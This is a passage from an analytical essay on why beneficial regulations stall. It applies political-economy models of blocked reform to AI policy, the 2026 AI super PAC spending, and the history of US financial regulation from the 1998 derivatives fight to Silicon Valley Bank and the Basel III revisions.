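Very few studies have looked at elections in which voters knew about a preventive policy. The closest case in Healy and Malhotra's work is Project Impact, a FEMA program of the late 1990s that gave communities $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in the planning. From 1996 to 2000, the change in the vote for the Democrats, who held the presidency, was 1.9 percentage points better in Project Impact counties than elsewhere. That is more than twice the gain from raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person. But FEMA chose the communities, and Healy and Malhotra acknowledge that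 other differences between the counties could explain the result.

Evidence from real elections also shows that acting on a disaster's apparent lesson can be unpopular, even in the places that suffered it. Gagliarducci, Paserman and Patacchini, in *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability*, found that members of Congress became more likely to support environmental regulation after a hurricane hit their districts. Those whose support increased tended to do worse at the next elections. Environmental regulation divides Americans far more than levees do, so the finding doesn't show that voters punish preparedness.

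Researchers could run a better test by following incumbents who had paid for prevention and randomly choosing which of their districts receive leaflets about it, before any disaster shows whether the money was well spent. Rivals would have to be free to attack the program, and researchers would compare official election results rather than stated intentions. The study would need a great many districts and more than one election, because effects of less than a percentage point are easy to miss. If the leaflets won votes, lack of information would be a large part of the problem. If they lost votes, especially for programs whose benefits are hard to check, Gailmard and Patty's suspicious voters would seem much more realistic. A precise estimate close to zero would suggest that people had heard about the prevention, perhaps approved of it, and voted for other reasons.

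## Why reforms with net benefits are blocked

Low salience can keep a popular safeguard from becoming law. But a reform can also fail when everyone understands it and votes on it. Economists and political scientists have described several ways this can happen, mostly in work on taxes and trade. How well their explanations apply to AI depends largely on who would pay for the rule.

### How a majority can vote against its own gain

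Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, showed that rational voters can reject a reform that would leave most of them better off, because some of the winners do not know in advance that they will win. Rodrik, in *Understanding Economic Policy Reform*, later gave a simpler example with 100 voters:

1. The reform would raise 51 people's incomes by 5 each and lower the other 49 people's incomes by 1 each. The net gain is 51 × 5 − 49 × 1, or 206.
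2. If all of them knew how they would fare, the reform would pass by 51 votes to 49.
3. Suppose instead that only 49 of the winners know who they are. The remaining 51 voters know that 2 of them will gain and 49 will lose, but not which.
4. Each of these 51 expects to gain (2 × 5 − 49 × 1) / 51, which is a loss of about 0.76. They all vote no, and the reform fails by 51 votes to 49.

Nobody in the example is short-sighted, afraid of risk or wrong about the reform's overall effect. The original paper makes the same point with an economy in which 60 per cent of people work in an industry that freer trade would hurt. A third of them would gain by moving to the other industry, but they cannot tell in advance who. The reform would benefit that third and the 40 per cent already in the other industry, who together make up 60 per cent of the population, but it is voted down because everyone in the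 first industry opposes it.

If the 51 winners compensated each loser with a payment of 2, all 100 people would come out ahead. But once the reform was in place, the winners would be a majority and could stop paying, because they would no longer need the losers' votes. The uncertain voters can foresee this, so a promise of compensation doesn't persuade them.

Uncertainty can also lead voters to adopt a reform that most of them later regret. In Fernandez and Rodrik's example, the reform brings a net gain but leaves 70 per cent of people slightly worse off, and they can vote to repeal it. Voters who adopt a reform find out how it affects them, but voters who reject one learn nothing new and will probably reject it again. This creates a bias towards the status quo. Voters who expect a repeal may even reject a reform that they would have accepted if it were permanent, because it isn't worth changing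 jobs for something temporary.

Fernandez and Rodrik think this explains why businesses in South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey opposed authoritarian governments' opening of the economy to trade, but later became the policy's firmest defenders. A comment on their model published in 2004, also titled *Resistance to Reform*, is more optimistic that reforms will last, arguing that people move into the activities a reform rewards and then vote to keep it.

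*Rodrik and Economic Policy Reform*, a post on the economics blog Bet On It, complains that Rodrik refuses on principle to consider the simpler explanation that voters underestimate how much reforms would benefit them. The complaint is fair when applied to the real world. The model shows that reforms can fail even if voters make no such errors, but Bechtel and Mannino's dam experiment suggests that they do make some.

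### Waiting for someone else to pay

Sometimes a policy stays in place even though everyone agrees it has to change. *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1991) explains this with the example of a government that has a large deficit. The government will have to raise taxes eventually, and until then it covers the gap by methods such as printing money, which causes inflation and hurts everybody. Either of two groups, say workers and business owners, could end the deadlock by accepting the larger share of the new taxes. But neither knows how much the other is suffering, so each holds out, hoping the other will give in first, in what is called a war of attrition.

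A group keeps waiting as long as the expected gain from waiting is greater than the cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the group that gives in pays 75 and its rival pays 25, so winning is worth 50. If another month of inflation costs a group 5, it should wait whenever it sees more than a 10 per cent chance that its rival will give in that month. If a crisis raises the monthly cost to 20, that chance must exceed 40 per cent. A more even split also makes waiting less worthwhile. If the shares were 55 and 45, winning would be worth only 10, and even at the original monthly cost the chance would have to exceed 50 per cent.

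In the full model, the deadlock ends at once if the split is even. It also ends at once if the groups know which of them suffers more, because that group has no hope of outlasting the other.

Alesina and Drazen's best illustration is France after the First World War. In 1922 the finance minister proposed raising income tax by 20 per cent across the board. Conservatives opposed him because they preferred indirect taxes, which the poor would mostly pay, and Socialists because they preferred a levy on capital. Eighteen months of inaction followed. The program that finally worked, in 1926, closely resembled one that had failed in 1924. This suggests that an adviser's failed proposal may pass later without any improvement.

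Rodrik points out that the model takes the unequal split of the burden as given. A government could design the package to share the burden more evenly, and the model doesn't explain why it would not. He is also wary of the broader claim that crises bring reform, because its supporters can always say that a crisis without reform was not severe enough.

### A few losers and many winners

The economist Mancur Olson gave the most familiar explanation of blocked reform in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. The hypothetical duty to report AI incidents would cost companies 10 million a year and spare the public 100 million in damage. If ten companies share the cost, each loses 1 million a year, and any of them could spend half of that on lobbyists and still save money in the first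 year. If 50 million people share the benefit, each gains 2. Few would write to their representative for so little, especially as they would get it whether they wrote or not.

Rodrik suggests judging a reform's political difficulty by how much income it moves between groups for each unit of net benefit. By his figures, abolishing a 50 per cent import tariff moves about five pesos between groups for every peso of net gain. This ratio omits the main difficulty with the reporting duty, which is that the losers are so few. By the ratio alone, the duty should be easy to pass, since it costs the companies 10 million for a net gain of 90 million.

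A small group can block a reform without winning over a majority if the political system has several veto points. In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis argued that policy becomes harder to change as more actors have to agree and as their views grow further apart. A bill with an 80 per cent chance of passing each of five independent stages would have only a 33 per cent chance of becoming law.

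A US federal law has to pass both houses of Congress and avoid a presidential veto, and most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated Bloomberg report from November 2026, concludes that this makes it much easier for a determined opponent to block AI legislation than for supporters to pass it. Opponents can also settle for weakening a bill.

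Veto points can hurt companies as well as help them. They make a law harder to repeal once it has passed, so they may protect a reform at the last stage of uptake after obstructing it at the earlier ones. They also make it harder for companies to get new laws they want, such as a national law overriding state rules on AI.

### Issues that few people follow

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper tried to explain when business gets its way. He compared fights over corporate takeover rules in several European countries and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted while the subject was technical and few voters followed it. Politicians depended on the managers' expertise, and informal committees did much of the rule-making. But voters were angry about executive pay, so politicians had a reason to act against the wishes of the people they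 normally consulted.

Culpepper studied only a few cases, and an event that makes an issue prominent, such as a scandal, may also weaken business in other ways. But his argument fits some of what happens with AI. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reported that House Democrats set up a commission in December 2025 to develop expertise on AI "in partnership" with AI companies and others. This is a sensible way to learn about a difficult technology, but it also gives the companies the kind of access that Culpepper found useful to managers.

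His finding also suggests that public outcry might get a law passed without deciding how strict it turns out to be. Officials usually write the detailed rules after the vote, when most people have stopped paying attention and the companies may have regained much of their influence.

### Whose wishes policy follows

Martin Gilens, whose disaster surveys found majorities in favour of prevention, had earlier studied with Benjamin Page how closely American policy follows public opinion. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a specific policy change. For each question, Gilens and Page estimated support among people in the middle of the income range and at the 90th percentile, recorded which side 43 powerful interest groups had taken, and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

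When one statistical model included all three influences, the views of the affluent and of the interest groups made a substantial difference, while those of middle-income people made almost none. Replying later to critics on Election Law Blog, Gilens and Page restated the finding in terms of less well-off Americans, who they said have "essentially no influence" over what their government does.

Critics answered that the rich and the middle class mostly want the same things. *When do the rich win* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien) found that the two groups agreed on more than 90 per cent of proposals, and that the rich won 53 per cent of the disagreements. Out of 1,000 proposals, the groups would disagree on fewer than 100, and the rich would win at most about six more of those than the middle class. *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (Enns) adds that even when the groups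 support a policy to different degrees, the outcome is about what a government serving the middle class would produce, because the policies one group likes most are usually also the other's favourites.

Both sides could be right, because Gilens and Page asked who influences policy, while their critics asked who gets the policies they want. Middle-class voters might have no influence and still be fairly content with the results. But that would do little to protect them on issues where they disagreed with the rich.

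For AI, the division between rich and middle-class voters probably matters less than the one between organised companies and everyone else. The critics' income figures provide little evidence about that second division. Gold cites a Gallup poll from September 2025 in which 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. In Gilens and Page's data, policy changes with that much public support happened only about 43 per cent of the time. Their sample also leaves out subjects too obscure for pollsters to ask about, where Culpepper would expect business to do best.

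### Who would pay for AI rules

The main proposals for AI differ a good deal in who would bear the cost:

| Proposal | Who would pay | Who would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Frontier developers, through staff time and later launches | The public, and firms that sell testing |
| Independent audits | Frontier developers, which would also have to open their records | The public, investors who want reliable information, and auditors |
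| Liability for harm | Developers, and perhaps businesses that use their models | People who suffer harm, and their lawyers |
| A pause in frontier training | Developers, investors, chip makers, data-centre builders, and people who would have used better models | Everyone, if the danger is real, and workers whose jobs AI would have replaced |

Testing and audits fit Olson's explanation closely. A handful of companies would pay for them, and those companies know it. The main beneficiaries are people who would otherwise be harmed in an accident, and they can't organise because they don't know who they are. A disaster changes this by identifying the victims, whose families can then campaign.

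Fernandez and Rodrik's model fits a pause better. A nurse cannot tell whether a pause would save her job or deprive her of a treatment she will need in ten years. If most people expect to lose slightly, they may oppose a pause that would benefit the majority. Fernandez and Rodrik's point about learning also favours temporary rules, because a reporting duty that expires after three years would show companies and voters what it costs. But companies may not invest much in complying with a rule they expect to disappear.

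In Alesina and Drazen's war of attrition model, deadlock hurts both sides, and that pressure eventually makes one of them give in. AI companies, or the United States and China, also seem to be waiting for each other to slow down first. The companies, however, can earn a lot of money while governments do nothing, so delay may hurt them very little until something goes wrong. Even then, harm to the public puts pressure on a company only if customers, voters or courts make the company suffer for it. Liability would do this directly, which is a good reason for advisers to want it and for companies to resist it.

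### AI money in the 2026 elections

In the 2026 midterms, two well-funded networks fought over AI regulation through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future (2025) wants a "consistent national regulatory framework" for AI and opposes separate state rules. Its donors include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The other network, Public First, wants stricter oversight. Its affiliate Public First Action raised $80 million, half of it from the AI developer Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Meta launched its own super PAC, partly to resist state regulation.

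NDTV Profit gives these figures for the two networks, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41 | 10 |

The win rates, 85 and 59 per cent, reflect which candidates the networks chose more than what their money achieved. Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats. *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* (Daily Caller News Foundation), drawing on WIRED's reporting, found that most of the network's candidates in competitive races lost. Both networks concentrated on primaries, where fewer people vote and many voters have never heard of the candidates. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept that put their spending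 on primaries at 50.7 million dollars. Only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested general elections.

Some of the early results favoured the industry. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reported that Leading the Future spent $1.4 million on four Texas Republicans, who all won their primaries or reached a runoff. The super PAC also spent more than $1 million on a Democrat in Illinois, who won.

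Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress in Manhattan. The attack helped him at first. He was far from the front-runner when it began, and *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) described the publicity as a boost to his campaign. Leading the Future spent about 8 million dollars against him, and he lost the primary in June. Bores blamed AI "oligarchs", but Public First had spent 15 million dollars on his behalf, so the industry did not win by outspending its opponents. Nobody can say whether he would have won if neither network had spent money on the race.

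His defeat also hurt the winners. It mobilised AI safety advocates, and OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of 25 million dollars. In November two other politicians who had written state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won House seats with Public First's help. In South Carolina, committees in or close to Leading the Future's network spent an estimated 4.1 to 4.8 million dollars to support the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost, although Donald Trump had carried the state by 18 points. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) treat the results as a rejection of the industry's donors. That may be partly right, but Democrats did well almost everywhere, including in races where AI was a minor subject.

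Groups that want tighter rules also spent money opposing candidates. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting, says that one such group, Guardrails Alliance, spent more than $1 million opposing a Democrat in California and a Republican in Montana, both of whom lost.

Backing a winner doesn't give a network control over how that person governs. Leading the Future spent over 2 million dollars on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then came out in favour of the state AI rules that its donors oppose. The money may have more effect on politicians the network never targets. A campaigner told WIRED that the network wanted to intimidate legislators into keeping quiet about AI safety. If that works, legislators won't introduce some bills, and a count of election wins would miss this effect. It would also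 miss the work of the industry's many registered lobbyists, which continues between elections.

Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects legislators to fear voters more than they fear this spending. In NBC's November exit poll, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, and in another exit-poll result 56 per cent called AI and data centres "crucial" or a major factor in their vote. But just before the election, HR NEWS reported that polls did not rank AI high among the issues deciding people's votes. The results may differ because people often call an issue important when a pollster names it. Data centres also raise worries about electricity bills that have little to do with the safety of AI models.

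If Culpepper is right, companies would probably have trouble building data centres where people object. Voters' anger about AI in general would do much less to help an incident-reporting rule, which could remain a quiet technical matter. One of Leading the Future's first advertisements, for a Texas Republican, praised investment in American technology and talked about beating China, but didn't mention AI.

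### Companies that ask for regulation

Some AI companies have asked for regulation, so it is not simply a burden to them. Anthropic is paying for campaigns to elect people who want more of it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had already told a Senate hearing in 2023 that the government should license developers of the most capable models. Even Leading the Future says it wants a regulatory framework, though one that would replace stricter state laws. Its dispute with Public First is largely over whether Congress should adopt a single national system that overrides state laws.

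Critics say that companies ask for rules that suit them. In October 2025 David Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that would damage start-ups. Cochrane and Thierer have made the same general charge about established companies. If complying with a licensing rule costs every developer 5 million dollars a year, a company with revenue of 10 billion spends 0.05% of its revenue on compliance, while one with revenue of 10 million spends half. The large company might gain overall because it would face fewer competitors.

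The charge is strongest against a licence that every developer needs before starting, and weaker against the laws that Wiener and Bores wrote, which put their main duties on the largest developers and so affect few start-ups. A company such as Anthropic could still benefit from those laws if it already did most of what they require and its large rivals did not. It may also sincerely believe that AI is dangerous. Both motives would often lead it to support the same bill, so we cannot tell from its support which one matters more.

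A company's motive for supporting a rule matters less than whether the rule brings a net gain. A reform that a few powerful companies want has a better chance at every veto point, and advisers who refused such allies would give up one of the few ways around Olson's problem. But relying on their support may mean accepting a weaker rule. A developer might support a requirement to publish safety reports, which it already writes, but oppose an outside inspector with the power to delay its next model.

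## What financial crises did to financial rules

Banks, like AI developers, are a fairly small group with a lot to lose from regulation and plenty of money to fight it, yet they have lost several of these fights after a crash. The American rules on derivatives are a useful case for tracing the five stages of uptake, because a regulator raised the problem ten years before the 2008 crisis and Congress acted less than two years after it.

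A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, the price of wheat or whether a borrower defaults. Firms trade standard derivatives on exchanges, where prices are public, but arrange over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives privately, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much a firm owes or to whom. If a large dealer fails, everyone who trades with it has reason to panic.

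### Brooksley Born's proposal

In 1998 Brooksley Born chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American futures markets. On 7 May the agency issued a concept release, a request for comments that often comes before a proposed rule. The CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) was part of a wider review of its rules for trading on and off exchanges. Born said that the OTC market had changed so much in a few years that the agency had to look at its regulations again. *Lessons Learned?*, a teaching case about the episode, gives the market's notional value as 29 trillion dollars. (Notional value is the sum on which the parties calculate their payments, and it is much larger than the amount they stand to lose.)

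Other officials had tried to talk her out of it. POGO's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* quotes notes of an April 1998 meeting where people worried that the market would move to London if the CFTC handled the matter badly. According to the notes, Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, admitted that the law contained contradictions but did not want to undercut the financial system by acting on them. Within hours of the release, Greenspan, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin and Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), announced they had "grave concerns" and might seek legislation.

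Their best objection was that the CFTC could cast doubt on whether existing contracts were legal. American law generally voided futures contracts made outside an exchange. If the CFTC seemed to suggest that private derivatives were futures, the losing side of a contract might refuse to pay and claim that the deal had been illegal all along. This was a real problem, but Congress could have solved it and still given a regulator power over the market. According to InvestmentNews, James Leach, who chaired the House banking committee, also said that a body set up mainly to oversee farm commodities knew less about finance than the three departments and agencies that disagreed with it.

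The opponents then tried to take away the CFTC's power to act. On 24 July, Born (1998) warned a House committee in *Testimony of Brooksley Born, Chairperson, Commodity Futures Trading Commission* that a bill before it would stop the agency from acting on part of the market, even in an emergency. Six days later, she told a Senate committee that she had similar concerns about a Treasury draft.

In September, Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with OTC derivatives worth more than a trillion dollars in notional value, nearly failed after losing most of its capital. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared that its failure would harm other firms, and brought together 14 banks and securities firms, which paid about 3.6 billion dollars to rescue it. The crisis involved the same kind of contracts Born had asked about, so it was close to an ideal warning for her case, but it didn't help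 her. On 13 October the Securities Industry Association's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Concept Release* (1998) restated the industry's disagreement with her, and later that month Congress used a spending bill to ban new CFTC rules for the market until the following spring. Because other financial firms had paid for the rescue, officials could see it as proof that the market could deal with its own failures.

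Born left office in June 1999. That November, a working group of regulators, which by then included her successor, unanimously advised Congress to exempt most OTC derivatives. President Clinton signed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act on 21 December 2000. The act removed most of the market from the CFTC's jurisdiction and overrode state gambling laws that might have applied to it. All the key decision-makers had heard and understood Born's advice, so it passed the first stage, but it failed at the second, and Congress then enacted nearly the opposite.

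### The crash and the 2010 law

The OTC market grew from 95 trillion dollars in notional value at the end of 2000 to 673 trillion in June 2008. In that market, the insurer AIG had sold credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, on about 79 billion dollars' worth of securities backed largely by mortgages. It did not have to hold the reserves against them that ordinary insurance requires. When the mortgages went bad and AIG's credit rating fell, its trading partners demanded collateral that it could not provide. On 16 September 2008 the Federal Reserve (the Fed) agreed to lend it 85 billion dollars, and the government's total commitment later passed 180 billion.

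President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on 21 July 2010. Under the act, dealers have to register and report their trades. They also have to pass standard contracts through a clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller, collects deposits from both and covers the loss if one of them fails. Congress gave regulators about a year to write most of the derivatives rules, but they took much longer:

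| Requirement | When it took effect |
|---|---|
| Clearing of common interest rate and credit swaps | From March 2013 |
| Trading of some swaps on electronic platforms | From February 2014 |
| Collateral for contracts that do not go through a clearing house | In steps, from September 2016 to September 2022 |
| Limits on speculative positions | Adopted in October 2020, after a court struck down the 2011 version |
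| SEC registration of dealers in the swaps it oversees | Late 2021 |

The last group of firms came under the collateral rules more than 24 years after Born's release.

We can't know whether her review would have prevented AIG's losses. Credit default swaps were a small part of the market in 1998, and she had only asked questions, not proposed the rules that Congress eventually chose. AIG's contracts were also custom-made, so even the 2010 clearing requirement might not have covered them. But requiring sellers to post collateral from the start would have made the contracts far more expensive to sell, and requiring them to report the contracts would have let somebody see how many AIG had sold.

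Most of the derivatives rules have lasted, and clearing houses now handle roughly three-quarters of outstanding interest rate derivatives. One exception is Dodd-Frank's requirement that banks move some of their riskier derivatives into units without government-insured deposits. Congress repealed most of it in December 2014, again through a spending bill. The New York Times had reported in 2013 that Citigroup's suggestions made up most of an earlier bill to do the same thing.

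### Why other warnings failed

Other economists gave broader warnings. At the Fed's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in August 2003, Claudio Borio and William White of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, presented *Whither Monetary and Financial Stability?* They argued that low inflation could hide a dangerous build-up of debt and asset prices, and that central banks should sometimes restrain a boom even when consumer prices were stable. At the same conference in 2005, Raghuram Rajan, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, argued in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* that pay in finance rewarded people for taking risks that seldom went wrong but could be disastrous when they did. He also thought a shock might make banks unwilling to lend to each other, as happened in 2007. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary,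 told the audience that the paper's premise was misguided.

Some of the world's most powerful central bankers were at these conferences, so they had heard the warnings. But the advice was hard to follow. Borio and White could not say when or where a crisis would begin, and restraining a boom means higher borrowing costs for people who see no problem. Even a crisis of this size did not lead governments to adopt every earlier recommendation. Rajan had wanted managers to leave some of their pay invested in what they managed, so that they would share in later losses. Dodd-Frank gave regulators until April 2011 to restrict pay that encourages excessive risk. They proposed rules in 2011, 2016 and 2024 but finished none of them.

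Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2009 to investigate what had caused the crisis. In January 2011 its six Democratic appointees concluded that people in finance and government could have avoided the crisis but had ignored the warnings. They blamed a widespread belief that markets would correct themselves and the political influence of an industry that had reported spending $2.7 billion on federal lobbying between 1999 and 2008. They called the 2000 derivatives law a key turning point. They also stressed that regulators had failed to use powers they already had. The Fed, for example, had been able to set national mortgage lending standards since 1994 but did not adopt strong ones until July 2008.

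The four Republican appointees dissented. Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas pointed out that several European countries also had housing bubbles and bank failures, despite having different regulators and lobbyists. They argued that American deregulation therefore could not be the main explanation, and put more weight on cheap credit from around the world and on firms that had made the same large bet on housing. Peter Wallison, who dissented separately, blamed the government's efforts to expand home ownership.

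If the three are right, following Born's advice would have made the crisis somewhat smaller at best. Their comparison is weaker evidence on whether *any* regulator could have prevented it, because Britain and Ireland had also chosen light supervision. The dispute weakens the idea that disasters teach governments what to do. After more than a year of investigation, the commissioners still split along party lines about the causes, and by then Congress had passed its law.

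### What governments built

Wilkinson and colleagues note that people still dispute whether the response succeeded, but not that it was large. In April 2009 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system and coordinates standards, replaced a weaker forum. In 2010 regulators from the main financial centres agreed on Basel III, a set of standards for bank capital. Capital is mostly shareholders' money, and it absorbs losses before they reach depositors or taxpayers. Basel III raised the minimum for common equity, the safest kind of capital, from 2 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted assets to 7 per cent including a buffer.

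Banks that score above set thresholds for size and importance face closer supervision and higher capital requirements. These thresholds resemble the trigger conditions that Wilkinson and colleagues want for AI, and are a good example of a trigger that works without a new political decision. Wilkinson and colleagues add that poorer countries had little say in rules meant to contain a crisis those countries had not caused.

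In the United States, Dodd-Frank also created a consumer regulator, restricted banks' speculative trading and required large banks to take stress tests, which estimate whether they could survive a severe recession. It called for almost 400 rules, and five years later regulators had finished about 63 per cent of them, by the law firm Davis Polk's count. The negotiators in Basel took until December 2017 to agree on the last part of Basel III, and the United States had still not put it into force at the start of December 2026.

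Culpepper argues that companies tend to get their way in the quiet period after the vote. Long delays extend that period and give the next government a chance to rewrite a rule before it takes effect.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Dodd-Frank imposed its stricter standards on banks with at least 50 billion dollars in assets. In May 2018 Congress, with votes from both parties, raised the threshold to 250 billion and let the Fed decide what to require of banks between 100 and 250 billion. The Fed relaxed many requirements for those banks in 2019.

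Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups, was in the group, with about 209 billion dollars in assets at the end of 2022. According to ANI's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*, it had invested heavily in long-term securities, which lost value as interest rates rose, and 94 per cent of its deposits exceeded the government insurance limit. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had lost 1.8 billion dollars selling securities. Customers withdrew more than 40 billion dollars the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another 100 billion. Regulators closed it on 10 March.

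Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, published a review seven weeks after SVB collapsed. He blamed the bank's managers first, but also the Fed. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed, about three times as many as its peers, yet Barr wrote that supervision "did not work with sufficient force and urgency" (Blockworks, *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*). He thought the loosening of 2018 and 2019 had contributed, partly because staff felt pressure to gather more proof before they acted.

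Barr's review also estimated that SVB had about 9 per cent fewer easily sold assets than the earlier liquidity rule would have required in December 2022, and 17 per cent fewer in February 2023. Under that rule, the bank would have had to hold more of these assets or borrow differently. That might have made it a little safer, but hardly safe enough to survive withdrawals of 140 billion dollars in two days.

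Michelle Bowman, who later took over Barr's post, never accepted his account. In June 2023 she objected that one board member had produced the report and that the others had not reviewed it before publication, according to Central Banking's *Fed’s Bowman questions Barr’s bank failures report*. In 2026 she hired the consultancy Starling to conduct another review, and she announced its first findings in September. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) reports that supervisors knew or should have known about the main weaknesses by March 2022. They were slow to act partly because some felt it was safer to wait until they were certain, and partly because it was unclear who had the authority to decide. Starling found that neither the 2018 changes nor any order from Barr's predecessor had caused the delay.

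The last finding should be treated with caution. Bowman had voted for the 2019 loosening (The American Prospect, 2026), and she announced the findings without releasing the full report. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the first part as mainly an assessment of three earlier government reviews. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the Fed of trying to rewrite history and objected to Starling's links with that predecessor, Randal Quarles. But Barr's review was not neutral either, because he was judging policies he had opposed, and his staff wrote it quickly.

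The two reviews agree that supervisors saw the danger and acted too late. In October, Bowman added that supervisors had issued 54 formal findings against SVB since 2019, none of which addressed the interest rate and liquidity risks that caused its failure (The Ritz Herald, *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*).

In a newspaper column on AI and bank supervision, the economist Amit Seru attributes the delay to supervisors' incentives. An examiner who intervenes and turns out to be wrong faces angry bankers and politicians, while an examiner who waits may see the problem disappear, or may have moved on before it does any damage. The officials who spent heavily on the millennium bug also feared blame, but their deadline was public and doing too little was the bigger career risk. Seru thinks Bowman's reforms do not solve this problem. He proposes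 software that would flag a serious deterioration and require examiners to explain why they were waiting.

SVB failed partly because the government had dropped a rule and partly because it did not properly implement the rules that remained. A new AI law could also fail through poor implementation, even if nobody repeals any of it. If the hypothetical incident office receives a worrying report but has to be certain there is a problem before it contacts the developer, the reporting duty will achieve very little.

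### Where bank capital rules stand in late 2026

The failure of SVB produced a push for stricter rules. In July 2023 American regulators proposed their version of the last part of Basel III, which went beyond the international standard. The banks lobbied hard against it, and the officials who had written it later left their posts. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) gives the estimated effects of that plan and of a softer one from 2024, and Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* gives those of the plan that replaced them:

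| Plan | Estimated change in required capital |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Up 16 per cent for the bank groups it covered |
| 2024 revision | Up 9 per cent for the largest banks |
| March 2026 | Down 4.8 per cent for the largest banks, 5.2 per cent for large regional banks and 7.8 per cent for smaller ones |

Estimates of the latest cuts to capital requirements vary. A law firm's memo, Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, puts them at 2.4 per cent for the largest banks and 3 per cent for large regional ones. A reform that was supposed to complete the response to the 2008 crisis would therefore lower requirements for both groups.

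Other changes went in the same direction. In November 2025 regulators had already eased a separate limit on borrowing by the biggest banks. This cut the capital requirement for parent companies by less than 2 per cent (Infobae, *Las autoridades de Estados Unidos aprueban la reforma de capital*, 2026). On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) announced final changes to its stress tests, which it says will make the tests more transparent and the resulting capital requirements less volatile. On 1 December Bowman told Congress that she expected the Fed to approve the main capital rules by the end of the month (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026). The advocacy group Better Markets has sued, alleging that she secretly met the heads of large banks to shape the rules. The Fed says the suit is premature because the rules are not final (Perera, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*,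 2026).

Banks want looser rules, but there is also a policy argument for them. In testimony to Congress in June, Bowman argued that requirements which do not match real risks push lending towards firms outside the banking system, where supervision is weaker (*Statement by Michelle W. Bowman*, 2026). Banks made about 60 per cent of American mortgages in 2008 and about 35 per cent in 2023. Capital rules are probably not the only cause of that fall, but if they did push lending out of banks, the risk still exists and is harder for supervisors to see.

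One part of the plan does respond to SVB, which had been able to leave unrealised losses on many of its securities out of its capital. Large regional banks would have to include such gains and losses, as Mondaq's *Agencies' Capital Proposals Seek To Reduce Regulatory Burden And Extend Capital Relief* explains. The change would take five years to phase in.

The overall loosening is also much smaller than the earlier tightening. Common equity at the largest American banks rose from about 5 per cent of risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to more than 12 per cent by 2015. A 5 per cent cut in a 12 per cent requirement would still leave it at about 11.4 per cent. Congress and the regulators have weakened the post-2008 rules, but nobody has proposed returning to the earlier ones.

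### Two readings of the response

Some scholars regard such weakening as normal. In *Political Bubbles* (2013), Nolan McCarty, Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal argue that American responses to financial crises are usually limited, late and open to reversal. They blame politicians' fixed beliefs and the many points at which a bill can be blocked, as well as the industry's money. They also say that serious reform often has to wait for another party to take power. One of their examples is the bankruptcy law that Congress passed in 1841, after the panic of 1837, and repealed in 1843. Dodd-Frank fits the account fairly well. Democrats passed it while they controlled both houses of Congress and the presidency, and lost the House four months later.

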